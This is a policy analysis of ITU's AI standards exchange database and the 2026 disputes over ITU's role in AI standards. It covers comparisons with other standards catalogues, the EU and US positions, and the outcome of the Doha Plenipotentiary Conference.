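The Scientific Panel did not meet until 3 March 2026, which explains why it had no connection to the database before then. IISD reported that the panel presented its first report in Geneva that July, at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. AI for Good took place in the same city that week, and ITU is part of the panel's joint secretariat, so it would have been easy to introduce the panel to the database. In its report to the Council, ITU discussed both but drew no connection between them.

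It is less clear whether the search for gaps is being carried out. If a user filters the catalogue by industry and finds nothing under farming, a standard may be missing, or the relevant body may not have joined or may have filed its standard under another heading. ITU also has a separate coordination group, which invites outside standards bodies to take part and whose tasks include supporting a gap analysis. The group widened its scope from machine learning to AI in January 2026, according to ITU's *JCA-AI* page. But its job is to coordinate ITU's own standards work, which is much narrower than searching for gaps across all AI standards.

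### How other tools compare

The AI Standards Hub, a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory, has the smaller catalogue, with more than 500 standards, but its *Standards Database* is in some ways better suited to the problem the Advisory Body described. The Hub labels each standard by topic, such as bias, explainability or privacy, and by whether it deals with terminology, processes or performance. Someone interested in transparency can filter for related topics and then for terminology, whereas ITU's published fields classify standards mainly by industry and use. The Hub also tracks laws, government strategies and standards roadmaps, which help a company work out why a standard might matter to it.

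The Hub lets users follow a standard and post replies about it, which allows a small version of the debate that Recommendation 3 called for. One entry, a CEN draft on trusted data transactions that the Hub last updated in April 2026, had no replies and no followers. One entry proves little, and a draft on data transactions was unlikely to attract much interest, but the lack of activity suggests that people won't debate standards there unless somebody organises it.

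China has gone further on definitions. On 31 December 2025, an AI standards committee under its industry ministry released a catalogue of over 840 international and 200 Chinese standards, and a separate database of more than 1,200 AI terms taken from published standards. Both appear in SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*, a report from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. The database shows that one committee could collect these terms within about a year of being set up, alongside its other work, though it does not settle which definition suits which purpose.

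US organizations have worked on the other missing tasks. A survey of AI standards by the ASCET Center of Excellence identifies the most critical gaps, according to ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026), though its aim is to help advance US leadership in AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) in January. A global exchange could have drawn on national efforts like these and checked whether poorer countries would list the same gaps.

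### Is a catalogue enough?

The database lists standards without evaluating them. A careful test method and a vague guide get the same fields, and the organisation that wrote each document also writes its description. A small firm with no expert on staff can find 20 candidates and still not know which to buy. Gill's worry about standards that overlap or are unfit for purpose also applies to the standards in the database.

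The database's makers can fairly answer that people must find standards before they can compare them. They built the catalogue quickly, and competing organisations agreed to contribute. Those organisations might have refused if ITU had planned to publish ratings, since they would have had little reason to submit documents for a rival to mark down. ITU's *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions* invites every standards community to join, and that invitation is easier to accept without the risk of a poor rating.

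But the missing definitions are harder to excuse, because quoting each standard's definition of transparency next to its title would not require anyone to say which is best. The standards bodies' focal points, who already supply the abstracts, could also supply the definitions, and copyright should be a manageable obstacle for a sentence or two.

Evaluating standards would need a different arrangement, because ITU runs the database and has a large stake in what it contains. In March 2026, ITU counted over 470 AI standards and related publications of its own, published or in development, while the whole database listed over 800. If ITU has entered all of its own, they make up more than half of the database. This does little harm in a list of links, but if ITU evaluated standards, it would be judging its own alongside those of its competitors.

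## The dispute over ITU's role in AI standards (2026)

ITU's large stake in the standards is one reason to be cautious about letting it run an exchange. Another is that governments control it. According to *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (ITU, 2026), ITU has 194 member states and over 1,000 other members, including companies and universities. Company engineers help write its standards, but only states vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years to set ITU's strategy and finances and elect its leaders. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains that everyone else attends as an observer, with few chances to speak in the main meetings.

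By contrast, anyone can take part in the IETF without paying a fee, participants decide by consensus, and anyone can read its protocols for free and choose whether to use them. Governments do not run ISO, IEC or IEEE either, although some of the national bodies in ISO and IEC are government agencies. A government that dislikes a project in one of these organisations has to win over the other participants, whereas at ITU it can also ask other governments to change the resolution that allows the project.

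This matters little for a catalogue but a good deal for a forum that debates standards, because the host would influence the agenda and who is invited, and governments could overrule the host. However, a small country with no software industry has the same vote at ITU as the United States, and it is unlikely to have equal influence in a committee of engineers.

### ITU's mandate and its request for money

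The Plenipotentiary Conference adopted a resolution on AI, Resolution 214, in Bucharest in 2022. Resolution 101 followed in 2024 and tied the work of ITU's standards committees to telecommunications and ICTs. In 2025, ITU's development conference in Azerbaijan passed a resolution proposed by Egypt. Under the resolution, ITU's development arm is to provide technical assistance and training, especially in poorer countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. Delegates needed 12 formal sessions over more than ten days to agree on it.

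ITU's AI work is broader than the titles of these resolutions suggest. In its March 2026 report to the Council, the group of 48 states that governs ITU between conferences, ITU said an internal review had found more than 100 AI activities. They included a farming advice service for smallholders in Lesotho and plans for school AI clubs in five African countries. The standards included some for running mobile networks and a new one for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems. That new standard addresses part of the gap on energy that the Advisory Body had identified, and ITU wrote it without an exchange to identify the need for it.

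ITU argued that its resources had to keep pace with this growth and asked for more funding for its AI work. It gave no amount in the report and left the details to a separate Council document. Its examples of growing activities were AI for Good, AI standards and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but not the database. ITU (2026) later reported that the Council had heard an update on AI and endorsed a draft strategic plan for the next Plenipotentiary Conference, in Doha from 9 to 27 November.

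The request is reasonable if member states want all of these activities. But a list of 100 projects mostly shows how much ITU does, and the states that fund it could equally conclude that it should do less.

### The EU's limits

European ministers came close to that conclusion on 8 June, when they approved the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026). They wanted an efficient ITU that focuses on its mandate and avoids duplicating other organisations' work. They also wanted "zero nominal growth" in the contributory unit, the fixed amount from which ITU calculates each state's payment. The unit would stay the same in Swiss francs, so inflation would reduce its value. ITU would then have to fund any additional AI work by cutting something else or finding donors.

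The ministers supported inclusive ICT standards based on human rights, in line with ITU's mandate and "in cooperation with relevant standardisation bodies". They took no position on an AI standards exchange. They also promised to defend the Global Digital Compact, which calls for collaboration but doesn't specify a host.

ITU can fairly point to the database in response to concerns about duplication. The EU's limits were also less strict than they sound. The ministers praised the AI for Good summits, which cover health, farming and education, so they evidently did not think ITU's mandate confined it to telephone networks.

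### The Internet Society's warning

In August the Internet Society raised a concern that went beyond AI standards. It warned that governments might use the Doha conference to expand ITU's authority over internet governance, internet standards and network design, which other organisations already handle. It said ITU's mandate originally covered international telecommunications but had gradually expanded into ICTs since 1998, and that ITU had done more and more studies on the internet. Some governments want it to go further.

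Its position on AI was milder. It supported ITU studies of AI as long as they stayed within ITU's technical remit and complemented work in other standards bodies and UN processes. The database largely meets these conditions, but an ITU forum that judged the IETF's standards probably would not.

The Internet Society's worry is fair, although it helps fund the IETF and so isn't neutral. A body that anyone can join has little to gain from supervision by one where only governments vote. But the Internet Society's case is weakened by the fact that free entry doesn't make participation equal. Large companies can afford to pay an engineer to follow a committee for years far more easily than a ministry in a poor country can. For that ministry, ITU's training programmes and its vote at the conference may be worth more than an open mailing list.

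### Who wanted a larger role for ITU

This is essentially the argument for giving ITU more to do, and Egypt acted on it with a resolution requesting assistance and training. Asian governments had gone further in 2024 with the Chinese-led proposal on AI safety and trustworthiness that APT lists.

Opponents can reply that ITU can train officials without writing standards for all of AI or evaluating other bodies' standards. The proposals for Doha did not clearly ask for either. Governments submitted six proposals to revise Resolution 214. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who listed them in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, called five of them modest. They came from the African and Arab regional groups, the European regional group CEPT, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. The Internet Society's fears therefore fit the proposals on internet governance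 better than those on AI.

### The American proposal

According to CircleID, the sixth proposal, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the resolution, removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

"What's In A Name?" (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term is the Trump administration's name for all AI, and that an executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to use it. The term would therefore not have limited the resolution to machines that are smarter than people. The ban was the more important change, and it was also a reversal, because the United States and Canada had jointly submitted one of the proposals behind the original resolution in 2022.

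The US administration apparently wanted ITU to have friendly leadership and a narrow role, and it was not trying to leave the organization. In February, the head of the US telecommunications agency, Arielle Roth, had promised to fight any move to make ITU an internet regulator but backed the re-election of its American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, according to Convergencialatina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026).

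On a plain reading, the ban would have ended much of ITU's advice to regulators, as well as its course on AI governance, whose first session drew participants from 33 countries. Standards for using AI in networks would have continued. The database would probably have survived, since listing an ethics standard is different from supporting AI ethics. But ITU could not have hosted the debate proposed in Recommendation 3, because it would have covered human rights. ITU's promise in the Seoul Statement to consider human rights when developing standards would also have been in doubt.

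There is a reasonable case for some limit, since telecommunications engineers have no special authority on ethics. But a ban would not remove ethical choices from technical standards. A committee that specifies how AI agents prove their identity also affects how easily others can trace the people who use them. If its members are not allowed to discuss that effect, they will still make the choice, but with less thought.

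### What Doha decided

The conference ended on 27 November. Of ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the official record of the conference's decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

The passage on AI in ITU's closing announcement is short. As reprinted by Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, it lists three priorities:

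- promoting the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies"
- supporting international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" ICTs
- helping developing countries build the skills and capacity to benefit from AI

ITU mentions neither the exchange nor the database there, nor any cooperation with other standards bodies on AI. The standards it describes are for ICTs, which is roughly the limit governments set in Resolution 101. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported that governments had agreed to expand ITU's work on AI. They may have expanded the amount of work, but the three priorities do not make ITU responsible for AI standards in general.

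It is harder to tell how much of the American proposal was adopted. ITU still writes "AI" in the announcement, which suggests that the new name failed, although a press office doesn't have to copy the wording of a resolution. The AI priorities don't include governance, regulation or ethics. Negotiators may have dropped them to satisfy the United States, or ITU may have kept its summary short. ITU says the member states reached consensus, so a complete victory for either side is unlikely.

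The resolution itself would settle this, but CircleID reported that ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November for authorised users only. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether or how delegates changed Resolution 214, whether ITU got the additional money for AI, or whether any decision covers the database. The restriction is an awkward start for an organisation that wants others to trust it with a shared catalogue, though ITU may well lift it after editing the texts.

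### Whether others would join

A UN-linked exchange would also need support from outside ITU. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance was an obvious place to seek it, because the Advisory Body had wanted the exchange to work closely with such a dialogue. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. ITU's headline afterwards, "Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities", gives no sign that coordinating standards was a main subject, though speakers may have raised it.

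In September, President Trump rejected international regulation of AI at the UN. This does not strictly rule out an exchange, since a forum that compares voluntary standards does not regulate anyone. It also does not stop American organisations from taking part. IEEE, which has its headquarters in New York, already contributes to the database. But the administration tried to ban ITU's work on AI governance, and would probably see such a forum as disguised regulation. The database is easier to defend because it has no power over anyone.

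Technology companies may also develop standards outside the UN. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan their own standards body. Their engineers know the most advanced models best and could probably write tests for them faster than an ISO committee. The companies would have little reason to spend time in a UN forum as well, unless governments or customers took its opinions seriously. But their plan also strengthens the case for an exchange, because another body could define safety differently, and companies that write the tests for their own products need outsiders to check their work. At a minimum, the new body could list its standards in the database, which would take almost no effort.

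China has more to gain from the established international system, where it is starting a growing share of AI standards projects. Other countries' experts can still change or reject its drafts, but a forum that helped international standards spread would also help the ones China had started. This gives the United States another reason for suspicion. It could instead be a reason to attend, since American experts can criticise a Chinese draft only if they are present.
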